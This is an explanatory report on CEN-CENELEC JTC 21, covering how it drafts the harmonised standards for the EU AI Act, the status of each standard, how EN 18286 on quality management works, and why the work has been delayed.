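# CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 and the harmonised standards for the EU AI Act

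## What is JTC 21, and what legal force do its standards have?

CEN-CENELEC Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) writes European technical standards for artificial intelligence. Its main job at present is to write the standards that support the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. The Act places its heaviest duties on the providers (roughly, the developers) of high-risk AI systems. These are systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and systems that serve as a safety component of a regulated product. JTC 21 works out in technical detail how providers can meet the Act's requirements and show that they have done so.

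### Goals in the law, detail in the standards

EU product law has divided the work this way since 1985 under what is known as the New Approach, as the European Commission explained in its reply to the European Ombudsman's inquiry into AI standard-setting. Legislators write only "essential requirements" into the law and leave the technical detail to European standards, since a parliament would be slow and poorly suited to settling matters such as test methods. Toys, machinery, medical devices and railways are all regulated this way. *From Policy to Practice* (2026), a set of CEN-CENELEC training slides for committee officers, explains that public authorities set mandatory goals and revise them when policy requires, while private organisations write voluntary standards on how to reach those goals, in line with the state of the art.

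Article 15 of the AI Act, for example, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity", but "appropriate" is too vague to test. Another set of slides, CEN-CENELEC's *Improving OJEU citation* (2026), offers as a model the requirement that a slicing machine shall not exceed an emission sound pressure level of 70 decibels, which an inspector can check with a sound meter. JTC 21 has to turn the Act's broad requirements into something similarly testable, for technology that is much harder to measure than a slicer.

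CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart) are private organisations, not EU agencies. Their members are national standards bodies, such as DIN in Germany. The *CEN and CENELEC Annual Report* for 2021 counted 43 of these bodies in 34 countries, so membership extends beyond the EU. EU law recognises CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, which covers telecommunications, as the organisations that can write harmonised standards. Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has requested in support of an EU law.

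### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021, two months after the Commission proposed the AI Act. According to CEN-CENELEC, they acted on recommendations in their own AI road map, their response to a Commission white paper and a German standardisation road map. The Danish standards body, DS, runs the secretariat. The committee's remit is wider than the AI Act. It produces standards on AI and the related use of data, advises other committees whose products contain AI, and considers whether Europe should adopt international standards, especially those of SC 42, the international committee on AI.

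Five working groups do the drafting and coordination. ILNAS's *AI Act and Standardization* (2025), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists them:

- WG 1 is the strategic advisory group.
- WG 2 covers operational aspects.
- WG 3 covers engineering aspects.
- WG 4 covers foundational and societal aspects.
- WG 5 covers cybersecurity for AI systems.

WG 2 does much of the standards work for the AI Act, covering risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

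Countries take part in JTC 21 through national delegations, so companies, universities and ministries cannot become members themselves. Each country's CEN and CENELEC members jointly send one delegation, and no more than three of its delegates should attend a committee meeting at once. The delegation is supposed to present a national position that takes account of every interest affected. People who want to take part apply to the standards body in their own country. In Luxembourg, for instance, they join a national commission on AI, which had 23 delegates in November 2025 and gives them access to both JTC 21 and SC 42.

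The national body can also appoint experts to a working group, which writes the text. CEN-CENELEC's *Internal Regulations Part 2* (2026), the organisations' common rulebook, says these experts serve "in a personal capacity". They should still know their country's position, because a draft that ignores national positions may fail when the countries vote on it. CEN says that experts confirm their employer, and their sponsor if that is someone else, when they sign the list of participants. CEN-CENELEC reported that the committee's chair spoke in July 2025 of more than 1,000 experts from over 25 countries.

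Only the national delegations vote. The other participants are observers: the Commission, the international standards organisations, European trade associations and the four recognised stakeholder organisations, which the EU funds to speak for small firms (SBS), consumers (ANEC), the environment (ECOS) and workers (ETUC). Observers can still have a good deal of influence. SBS convenes WG 2, which drafted the quality management standard, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness within WG 1, with a co-chair from ANEC. The Commission had seven officials registered as observers when it replied to the Ombudsman, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is carried out. These officials attend meetings, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they do not write the standards.

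Outsiders see little of this because the rulebook keeps working documents within the cooperating bodies. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) refers readers who want details of a draft to their national body. The European Ombudsman pressed the Commission for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), dated 27 November.

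### The chair

Sebastian Hallensleben chairs JTC 21. A CEN-CENELEC (2026) report on a conference in Shanghai named him as chair in August 2026, as did the programme of a Brussels forum that September. The Technical Boards of CEN and CENELEC, which supervise all technical committees, appoint a chair on the secretariat's nomination. A term lasts at most six years, with extensions of up to three years. If his first term began with the committee in 2021, it would end in 2027 at the latest.

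Hallensleben has a doctorate in physics and first worked in software development and systems design for the financial and telecoms sectors, according to OECD's *Sebastian Hallensleben*. He later headed digitalisation and AI at VDE, the German association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, where he also advised the German parliament, federal ministries and the Commission. The forum's speaker page, Informa Connect's *Sebastian Hallensleben*, now lists him as Chief Trust Officer at Resaro, a company that tests AI systems. He also co-chairs work on AI risk and accountability at the OECD, whose definition of AI many governments have borrowed.

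The chair has less power than the title suggests. The chair has no vote and must set aside any national point of view. The Technical Boards approve the scope and work programme, and the committee as a whole appoints the convenors. The chair does judge whether there is consensus, which means the absence of sustained opposition on key issues from the interests concerned, not unanimity. In consultation with the secretary, the chair decides when a draft is ready to go out for a vote. If consensus is in doubt, the national members can settle the matter by majority. In a committee with this many participants, the power to decide when an objection is no longer "sustained" is significant, though procedural.

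Hallensleben has broadened his public account of what AI standards are for. In Shanghai in July 2025, he stressed legal certainty for developers, especially in high-risk applications. At the same conference a year later, he described a move "from regulatory alignment towards market empowerment", with standards for measurable quality, test methods and quality indicators. Buyers could use such indicators to compare two legal products. This is a sensible aim for a standards committee, but it differs from the work the Commission is waiting for.

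### From request to citation

A harmonised standard begins with a standardisation request, a Commission decision that lists the standards it wants and sets a deadline. Without a request, the Commission cannot later cite the standard. CEN and CENELEC can refuse a request but cannot accept one conditionally, and accepting commits them to deliver on time. The Commission made its request for the AI Act in 2023 (M/593) and replaced it in 2025 (M/613).

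JTC 21 then opens a project for each standard, which requires an eight-week ballot and a commitment from at least five countries to take part. From then on, a "standstill" bars national bodies from publishing competing standards on the subject. A working group writes the draft. The usual timetable in CEN-CENELEC's *Understanding the CEN Standardization process* (2026) gives a committee 68 weeks for its own writing, split between the periods before and after the public enquiry. Before the enquiry, a standard that European experts write from scratch also goes through a quality check and an assessment as a "mature draft", so that gaps in its coverage of the law can be found in time to fix them.

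The public enquiry follows. Editing and translation take about 13 weeks, and then the draft, now marked prEN, is open for comment for 12 weeks, or 16 if a member asks for more time. Anyone can comment through a national body, and the national bodies vote. The committee must decide how to handle every comment. If the vote is positive, the assessment is favourable and the committee accepts no technical changes, it can skip the next stage and publish.

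Otherwise the final draft goes to a formal vote, which lasts eight weeks. At this point the text is nearly frozen. National bodies vote yes or no without conditions and must give reasons for a no, and only obvious editorial errors can still change, apart from limited technical repairs that the Technical Board may approve in exceptional cases. (In October 2025 the Technical Boards adopted special measures to speed up JTC 21's work, as CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced.)

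The threshold depends on which of the two organisations leads the project. Where CEN leads, a draft needs two things:

- at least 55% of the votes cast, and
- yes votes from countries with at least 65% of the population of all the countries that voted.

Abstentions do not count. If 30 national bodies vote, 17 must be in favour, but a few large countries voting no can still defeat the draft on the population test. CENELEC requires a simple majority of the votes plus 71% of the weighted votes. For standards that the Commission has requested, both organisations count the votes twice, once for all members and once for a core class, which the rulebook calls "blue-type" members. If only the core class reaches the threshold, the standard still passes, but it binds only the core members and any others that voted for it. If the full membership reaches the threshold and the core class does not, the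 matter goes to the Technical Board, where the core class makes the final decision.

An approved text becomes a European standard, or EN. National bodies must publish it unchanged as a national standard, normally within six months, and withdraw any conflicting standard. The Commission must assess the EN before it can have any special effect under the AI Act.

In many sectors the Commission relies on outside consultants for this assessment. For the AI Act it has chosen to use its own staff, from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They work from a checklist that the Commission agreed with CEN and CENELEC, and they tried it out on all the drafts in February 2025. The main criteria are these:

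- The requirements are coherent with EU legislation.
- The text does not interpret the law or repeat it unsuitably.
- The wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- The tests are reproducible and appropriate, so that compliance is objectively verifiable.
- The requirements concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a company.
- An annex shows precisely which clauses support which legal requirements.

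Across all sectors, the most common reasons for failure between January 2024 and November 2025 were an annex that did not match clauses to the law correctly or in enough detail, tests that did not allow objective verification, and unclear wording. AI drafts seem vulnerable to all three problems because the field has few settled test methods. The criterion about products also suits a physical product, such as a slicing machine, better than a quality management system, which concerns how a company works. The Commission presumably interprets the criterion loosely for such systems, since Article 17 of the Act requires providers to have one.

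If the Commission is satisfied, it adopts a decision and cites the standard by publishing its reference in the Official Journal of the EU. So far, the only AI Act standard to be cited is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. It came out in the summer of 2026, according to Dr. Datenschutz's *ISO 42001 jetzt auf Deutsch*, and the Commission announced its citation on 19 October, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. After citation, a member state or the European Parliament can still object that a standard falls short of the law, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

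### What a cited standard does

Article 40 of the AI Act attaches a presumption of conformity to cited standards. If a high-risk system complies with one, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission's guidance on standards, this in practice shifts the burden of proof to any public authority that doubts the system. The authority can still rebut the presumption by proving that the system does not meet those requirements.

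The standards are legally voluntary. A provider may follow a different method, an international standard or its own engineering judgement, and be just as compliant. It then has to show for itself that it meets each requirement, without knowing whether an authority will accept its case. Large firms with legal departments can manage this, but for a small firm the cited standard may be the only affordable option in practice.

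The presumption is also limited to the legal requirements that the standard covers. A standard need not cover every requirement in the law, and its annex (called ZA or ZZ) lists those it does cover. A provider that fully follows EN 18286 can rely on it to show that its quality management system meets Article 17, but not that its training data are good enough or that a human can properly oversee the system.

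Under Article 41, the Commission may adopt common specifications, which are its own technical rules, if standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver inadequate work, and no suitable citation is expected soon. These specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but a provider that departs from them must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to write any but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate, and that guidance could fill gaps in the meantime. In October 2026 it proposed to clarify the use of common specifications as part of a wider reform of standard-setting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026).

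For biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, a cited standard shifts the burden of proof and also affects who may assess compliance. Under Article 43, a provider that has applied harmonised standards or common specifications may either assess itself or use a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. If the standards do not exist, or the provider has applied them only in part, it must use a notified body. Providers of most systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, including recruitment, assess their own compliance whether or not they follow a standard. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the assessment procedure for that product.

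On a plain reading, biometric providers cannot yet choose self-assessment, because the one cited standard does not cover the technical requirements for the system itself. Each further citation brings that choice closer. Some time remains, since the Act takes full effect only in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

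## What has JTC 21 been asked to write, and why not adopt the international standards?

The Commission sent its first request, M/593, in May 2023, when the AI Act was still a proposal. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) said the aim was to "prepare the necessary technical ground" for the future law. A dashboard that JTC 21 published in ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024) lists the request's ten subjects: risk management, the quality and governance of datasets, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management (including monitoring once a product is on the market) and conformity assessment.

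M/613 replaced that request in June 2025, mainly to bring it into line with the Act as adopted. M/593 supported "Union policy on artificial intelligence" in general, whereas M/613 names the Act and covers only high-risk systems. M/613 also moved the deadline from April to August 2025 (JTC 21 missed both dates). The work programme hardly changed, and JTC 21 continued the projects it had opened under M/593. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that the request covers Articles 10 to 15, 17 and 43 of the Act. Article 9, on risk management, is missing from that list, presumably by mistake, since JTC 21 is writing a risk management standard in response to the request.

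Neither request covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. The Act allows for harmonised standards on these models, but the Commission had not asked for any by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research. The Commission instead points developers to a Code of Practice, which it presents as a compliance tool comparable to harmonised standards, although the code gives no presumption of conformity.

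### The standards and their stages

JTC 21 originally planned to cover five of the ten subjects in one document, the "AI trustworthiness framework", numbered prEN 18229. It has since divided the framework more than once, and lists from different months contradict each other. In 2025 Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on quality and standards, showed two parts, with logging, transparency and human oversight in part 1 and accuracy and robustness in part 2. By July 2026 ILNAS listed three parts, one each for logging, transparency and human oversight, and none for accuracy and robustness.

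Accuracy and robustness now have their own documents, prEN 18229-4 and prEN 18229-5. Both projects began on 4 August 2026, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* and DIN's matching entry for part 4. DIN still lists part 2 under the old title "Accuracy and robustness", although its abstract describes a standard on transparency. A robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, also sends readers to part 2, but the robustness requirements will be in part 5.

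The risk management draft is among the most advanced of the remaining standards. National bodies received it for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives a planned publication date of 30 March 2027. The planned date for the logging standard is 30 May 2027, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*. The Finnish standards body, SFS (2026), announced that its comment period on risk management would close on 9 July, while the German one ran until 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026). The citation of EN 18286 took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

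| Number | Subject | AI Act article | Latest stage found | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Cited, 14 October 2026 | Digital Policy Alert |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Public enquiry; German comments closed 11 November 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Sent to public enquiry, 28 May 2026 | iTeh Standards |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft issued; German edition dated January 2027 | DIN |
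| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Draft issued; German edition dated September 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15 | Project began 4 August 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15 | Project began 4 August 2026 | DIN |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | In development, July 2026 | ILNAS |
| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development, July 2026 | ILNAS |
| prEN 18284 | Quality and governance of datasets | 10 | In development, July 2026 | ILNAS |
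| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | 43 | In development, July 2026 | ILNAS |

Work on accuracy and robustness is further along than the August start date suggests. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the working group had finished a joint draft and was about to send it to the Commission. The new projects presumably start from that text, but they still have to go through the whole formal procedure.

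JTC 21 also has plenty of work outside the request, including on the competences of professional AI ethicists. In July 2026, ILNAS counted 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 in development. One of them, technical report 18347, will explain how the harmonised standards fit together. It contains no requirements and gives no presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *prCEN/CLC/TR 18347 Overview and architecture of standards*.

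### What EN 18286 requires

Article 17 requires a quality management system, which is a company's documented set of responsibilities, procedures and checks for making sure its products meet requirements. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), EN 18286 sets out how to define, run and maintain this system in any sector.

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the draft that went to public enquiry, shows how the standard works, though details and clause numbers may have changed since. A provider first identifies the legal requirements that apply to it, decides which AI systems the quality system will cover and writes a compliance strategy. Management then assigns responsibilities and provides staff and money. The longest part of the standard covers each AI system's life cycle, from design and testing to deployment, later changes, monitoring and fault handling.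 Finally, the provider reviews how well the quality system works and improves it. A small firm can meet the requirements more simply than a large one, provided the level of protection stays the same. A company that already runs a quality system under another law, as makers of medical devices do, can build the new requirements into it.

Judging by the clause headings in the draft, the match with Article 17 in Annex ZA runs roughly as follows:

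- Strategy for regulatory compliance: clause 4.4
- Design, testing and validation: clauses 8.3 and 8.4
- Data management: clause 8.5
- Risk management: clause 8.1, with prEN 18228 to supply the method
- Monitoring after the product is on the market: clause 9.4
- Reporting of serious incidents: clause 9.5
- Communication with authorities: clause 7.3
- Record-keeping, resources and accountability: clauses 4.5, 7.1 and 5.3

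A clause with no counterpart in the Act gives no presumption of conformity. For example, the draft has a clause on environmental sustainability, which Article 17 does not mention.

EN 18286 uses "quality" in an unusual sense. In ISO 9000, the general vocabulary for quality management, quality is the degree to which a product fulfils the requirements of customers and other interested parties. In EN 18286 it means fulfilling regulatory requirements, including those on health, safety and fundamental rights. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026), in *EN 18286 Your Guide to the Next Major AI Quality Standard*, point out that this brings the people affected by a system into the definition. For example, a hiring system that discriminates against a job applicant is of poor quality under EN 18286, even if the employer, who is the customer, is satisfied with it.

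### A worked example: software that screens CVs

For example, a small firm might sell software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The high-risk rules apply to recruitment software from 2 December 2027. If the firm applies EN 18286 in full, it writes a compliance strategy, names the people responsible, sets tests that each new version must pass before release, and sets out how it will collect data, monitor the product and report serious incidents.

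An authority must now presume that the firm's quality management system meets Article 17. The firm does not need a certificate for this, because the presumption follows from complying with the standard. Nor, as a provider of recruitment software, does it need an outside assessor. (Naderi and colleagues work for BSI, the British standards body, which sells certification. Their slides wrongly tell readers that every high-risk provider must undergo third-party assessment.)

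Suppose the software ranks women who have taken a career break below men with similar experience. EN 18286 obliges the firm to have a procedure for managing training data, but the draft's outline leaves the tests for representative data and bias to other standards. The authority could accept the procedure and still find that the data breach Article 10. The firm therefore has to show by other means that:

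- it has identified and reduced the risks to applicants (Article 9);
- its data are relevant and sufficiently representative, and it has looked for bias (Article 10);
- its technical documentation is complete (Article 11);
- the software logs events (Article 12) and comes with usable instructions for employers (Article 13);
- a recruiter can understand and override the ranking (Article 14);
- the software is accurate, robust and secure enough for the job (Article 15).

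The provider must also carry out the conformity assessment, sign the declaration of conformity and register the system. Even within Article 17, the presumption of conformity covers only the management system, so a firm with an excellent procedure for reporting incidents still breaks the law if it fails to report one.

For the "other means", the firm could use the international standards on data quality (the ISO/IEC 5259 series), a JTC 21 draft it has bought, or its own tests, with reasons for choosing them. AESIA wrote its non-binding guides for this interim period. Article 17 requires a provider to record which technical specifications it applies and, where harmonised standards do not cover a requirement, how it will comply instead. The firm's quality system therefore also records how it meets the requirements that EN 18286 does not cover. As JTC 21's other standards come out, the firm can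 use them to replace these explanations one at a time.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

SC 42 published ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI, in December 2023, before JTC 21 had a draft of its own. Companies can obtain certificates for it. But according to Adam Leon Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the Commission's AI Office indicated in May 2024 that the standard was not fully aligned with the final text of the Act. Smith edited EN 18286, so he has a stake in the matter, but the published texts support his account.

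ISO/IEC 42001 is about how responsibly an organisation develops or uses AI, while Article 17 is about whether a provider can keep each of its high-risk systems within the law. According to Naderi and colleagues, the international standard does not cover three things that Article 17 requires: a strategy for regulatory compliance, the reporting of serious incidents and communication with authorities. It does cover data management, but only in a set of controls from which an organisation chooses those it considers relevant, whereas the Act makes data management mandatory for providers.

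The two standards overlap heavily in their general management clauses, which cover leadership, planning, staff, documents and review. A company with a working ISO/IEC 42001 system has done much of the organisational work for EN 18286, and an annex to the draft shows which clauses correspond. The remaining work is harder and specific to each product, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can make it difficult to see how much of that work is missing.

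JTC 21 is nevertheless adopting ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. The public enquiry ran until 12 February 2026, and ETUC noted at the time that the standard was not intended to be harmonised under the Act. This will confuse people, because the adopted standard will carry the letters EN, like EN 18286, but will give no presumption of conformity.

### Working with SC 42, and where JTC 21 declined to

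CEN cooperates with ISO under the Vienna Agreement of 1991, and CENELEC cooperates with IEC under the Frankfurt Agreement of 2016. A European committee can adopt a finished international standard, or both sides can develop a new one in parallel, with one side leading and both voting on the same text. This is meant to prevent duplicate work and conflicting standards.

JTC 21 has used both routes. It has adopted SC 42's standards on AI terminology (ISO/IEC 22989), machine learning systems (23053), risk management guidance (23894) and the data life cycle (8183). In December 2023 it also adopted an overview of robustness testing for neural networks unchanged, as Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) records, and it has since adopted at least one part of the 5259 series on data quality. The parallel projects include ISO/IEC 24970 on logging, which may support part of Article 12 if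 the Commission assesses it favourably. In 2024 JTC 21 stated on its dashboard that its policy was to base work on international texts wherever possible, "to minimize divergence and speed up delivery", and to write European ones where necessary or more efficient.

That year the committee decided that two key standards, on risk management and trustworthiness, called for the exception. It declined to develop them jointly with ISO/IEC "due to the specificities of the European context", ETUC reported. There was a substantive difference on risk management, although the phrase sounds like polite protectionism.

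ISO's general standard on risk management, ISO 31000, on which SC 42's AI guidance builds, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the relevant harm is to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. For the CV-screening firm, a 2% chance that the software wrongly rejects a good candidate may be an acceptable business risk, because employers will fill their vacancies anyway. The rejected candidates bear the loss, and if they are disproportionately disabled or over 50, their fundamental rights are at stake. An organisation can follow ISO 31000 conscientiously and accept that outcome, because the definition requires it to count harm to others only when that harm affects its own goals.

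The draft standard prEN 18228 starts from harm to people. It describes how a provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, controls those risks and checks that the controls work. Providers must set objective criteria for which risks are acceptable, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. That gives them considerable discretion, and some will set lenient criteria, but the criteria must at least address the right risks.

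There is still a strong case for staying closer to SC 42. A company that sells in Europe, Japan and Canada would rather run one set of procedures than three, and for a small exporter the extra cost may decide whether it enters the European market. World Trade Organization rules also call for standards bodies to build on international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. Experts on AI standards are scarce, and many sit on both committees. Adopting a finished text is also much quicker than writing a new one, and JTC 21 has missed two deadlines. JRC's *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that the international standards under consideration already covered part of the Act's requirements, and that JTC 21 planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps.

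Much of this supports sharing vocabulary, data-quality measures and test methods, as JTC 21 does, because a European version would add little. The case for sharing is weaker on what counts as harm or what a provider owes the authorities. The EU has settled those questions in law, and SC 42, whose members include the American and Chinese standards bodies, has no reason to write the EU's answers into a global standard. JTC 21 was probably right to write its own standards for risk management and quality management. The case for its own trustworthiness framework is less clear, because logging and robustness testing are largely technical. JTC 21 is still working with SC 42 on logging, which suggests that it agrees.

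### Are general standards too vague to test against?

Most of the requested standards are horizontal, meaning that they apply to every sector. *Lost in Vagueness*, a paper from November 2025, argues that this makes them too general to be much use for testing robustness. According to the paper, a claim of robustness has to specify which aspect of a system's performance should stay stable, which disturbances it should withstand, and in what setting, all of which depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

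The CV-screening software, for instance, should give an applicant the same rank whether she sends a PDF or a Word file, and whether she writes "led a team" or "managed staff". Software that reads X-rays has to cope with a different scanner or a patient who moves. A standard that covers both can require the provider to identify likely disturbances and test for them, but it can hardly specify which ones, or how large a drop in performance is too much. An auditor can then check that the provider ran some tests, but whether they were the right tests remains a matter of opinion. The request calls for at least a range of technical options that providers can assess and use, and the paper finds that the planned standards do not yet go into that much detail. The paper proposes several layers of standards, with general requirements at the top and more specific ones below.

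Defenders of the horizontal approach can reply that detail may follow sector by sector once a common base exists. Product safety standards have often developed this way, and JTC 21 has already begun work on more detailed standards for particular techniques, with prEN 18281 covering the evaluation of computer vision and ISO/IEC 23282 the evaluation of language processing. The state of research also limits what any committee can specify at present. According to JTC 21's dashboard in 2024, not much more content was available on robustness for neural networks, "since this is the frontier of research at the moment". Inventing precise thresholds in such a field might do more harm than leaving them open.

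This answer is fair for the long run, but it does little to help a provider who must comply by December 2027 or an authority that has to decide whether a particular system is robust enough. Vagueness could also prevent a standard from being cited, since the Commission requires tests that allow objective verification. That requirement was easier to meet in EN 18286 than it will be in the technical standards, because it is much easier for an auditor to check whether a company has a procedure for reporting incidents than whether its software is robust.

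## Why are the standards late, and what has been done about it?

M/593 gave CEN and CENELEC 23 months, until 30 April 2025, to deliver the standards. On 1 August 2024, the day the AI Act entered into force, Hallensleben told the news service MLex that the deadline would probably move and that the aim was now to balance good standards against timely delivery. In *Deadline for AI standards to be postponed, EU standards chief says*, Brandstätter (2024) put the new completion date at the end of 2025.

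In April 2025, CEN-CENELEC told Euronews (2025) that the standards, by then scheduled for August, would take until 2026. Two months later, the Commission still wrote August 2025 into M/613 as the second deadline, although CEN-CENELEC had already said it would miss that date. (European Parliament Research gives the deadline as August 2025, but the JTC 21 secretariat gave it as August 2026 in slides for a Council working party, Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025).) The slides, from September 2025, forecast the first standards for the third or fourth quarter of 2026. At the time, the high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, so providers would have received the first standards at about the time they had to comply, or later.

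According to CEN-CENELEC, the Technical Boards set the fourth quarter of 2026 as the target for the standards in October 2025. By early December 2026, only EN 18286 had met it. Interim dates slipped too. In December 2025, ETUC expected the draft on logging, transparency and human oversight to go to public enquiry on 23 January 2026, and the draft on accuracy and robustness to follow on 11 February. The logging part went to enquiry at the end of May, and accuracy and robustness became separate projects only in August.

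### A short deadline and a hard subject

The original deadline was too short for almost any European standard. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Unlocking Europe's Prosperity*, harmonised standards that European experts wrote from scratch took an average of 3.1 years to draft in 2024. CEN and CENELEC approved EN 18286, the quality management standard, in June 2026, about 3.1 years after May 2023, so it took about as long as the average.

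CEN and CENELEC have an interest in these figures, because they published them to rebut a claim that standards take eight years, and they attribute about half of the total time to the Commission. But the average total of 6.1 years, measured from preparing the request to citation, comes from the Commission's own evaluation. CEN and CENELEC also accepted the request, including its deadline.

Standards for other EU laws have also been late. Adam Leon Smith, the editor of EN 18286, gives examples on his blog. Nearly all makers of radio equipment had to plan for expensive outside assessment of certain cybersecurity duties until a harmonised standard arrived in 2025, and the revision of the EU's cement standard has been under way for over a decade.

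A short deadline doesn't explain why the other standards are so far behind EN 18286. One possible reason is that JTC 21 started before the law was final. The Commission sent its request 14 months before the Act appeared in the Official Journal, and an article by CEN-CENELEC staff in The European Files describes working in parallel with the legislators as a way to have the standards ready by August 2026. But nobody could settle how a standard's clauses matched the Act's articles until the articles were final. The early start accounts for some of the time lost up to mid-2024, but not for much of the delay since.

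The novelty of the subject explains more of the delay than slow procedure does. The JTC 21 secretariat called the standards highly complex and "the first of their kind" in its slides for the Council. Smith writes that the regulator is asking for standards in areas with no existing state of the art, and the CEN-CENELEC staff make a similar point about trustworthiness. The order in which the drafts have advanced supports this view, because a delay caused mainly by slow procedure should have affected all the standards about equally. Quality management came first, and companies have followed general quality management standards for decades. The drafts furthest behind in October 2025 concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias, according to the law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025).

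The secretariat also blamed the effort of reaching consensus, especially with so many experts who were new to writing standards. Smith's *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* describes the committee as the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the standards community has seen. The risk management draft alone drew more than 400 "reconsideration requests", which the working group was still going through in December 2025. Yet at the November 2025 plenary in Copenhagen, which had around 200 registered participants, the Commission put the delay down largely to a shortage of technical expertise. Both explanations can be true, because few of the many people who can object to a paragraph on dataset quality can write one that an auditor could test. ETUC noted in its newsletter after the plenary that the dataset standard needed more contributions.

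### What the Commission found in the drafts

In February 2025 about a dozen officials from the Commission's digital department and the Joint Research Centre reviewed every draft. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the main problems they found were the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission had also criticised the large number of standards, according to *Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site. JTC 21 was then planning around 35, including those that other standards only referred to.

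A weak draft can delay the committee by months. In autumn 2025 the cybersecurity group sent its draft to the Commission to preview before the public enquiry. The Commission listed the changes it would need before it could cite the standard, and the drafting team began what ETUC called a "comprehensive redrafting exercise". The group hoped to finish addressing the resulting comments by the end of January 2026. The Slovenian edition of CEN-CENELEC's draft is dated July.

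Part of the delay came from deciding what each document should cover. The committee approved new scopes for the two parts of the trustworthiness framework only in autumn 2025, more than two years after the request, and has since divided the framework again. At the end of 2025 the risk management group was still clarifying which organisations its standard applied to. The committee's relationship with SC 42 was also in dispute. JTC 21 had declined in 2024 to develop two key standards jointly with SC 42, but Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Brussels regulatory assertiveness collides with standards development process diplomacy* reports that many people wanted work to pause until it was clear how the European and international standards would connect. A pause would have made the delay worse. But because JTC 21 settled its scopes so late, it will have to rewrite text it thought was finished,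 and that part of the delay was avoidable.

### The October 2025 shortcut

The Technical Boards first cleared the committee's desk. On 30 September 2025 they postponed any new project unrelated to the Commission's request until JTC 21 had dealt with the enquiry comments on the requested standards, ETUC reported. Two weeks later they adopted three measures to speed up the requested standards themselves:

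- A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then send them to the working groups "for information and final comments".
- If national bodies approved a draft at the public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote.
- In that case, JTC 21 would deal with the enquiry comments in the next edition of the standard, starting right after publication.

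The ordinary rules already allow the committee to skip the formal vote when a text needs no technical changes. Deferring the comments is a bigger step, because it rules such changes out. For example, a consumer group might point out during the enquiry that the tests in the bias standard miss discrimination against older job applicants. Normally the committee would have to decide how to deal with this before publishing. Under the October measures, it could publish the text unchanged. If the Commission then cited the standard, providers could rely on the faulty tests until the next edition replaced them.

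The leaders of several standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to bring back the consensus process, in a letter MLex reported on 23 October in *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that handing drafts to a handpicked group broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. Their objection carries weight because they were responsible for getting the standards written and had as much reason as anyone to want them finished.

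According to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is 'exceptional,' EU standard-setters say* (2025), CEN and CENELEC replied the same day that the decision was "exceptional" and meant to ensure timely delivery. In their fuller statement, they pointed out that the working groups would see every draft and that the enquiry would stay open to everyone. The Commission supported the measures. According to ETUC, Hallensleben worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan that took the concerns into account. He had written in *Generative AI and international standardization* (2025) that standards draw their legitimacy from consensus and from including all relevant stakeholders, though with limits in practice.

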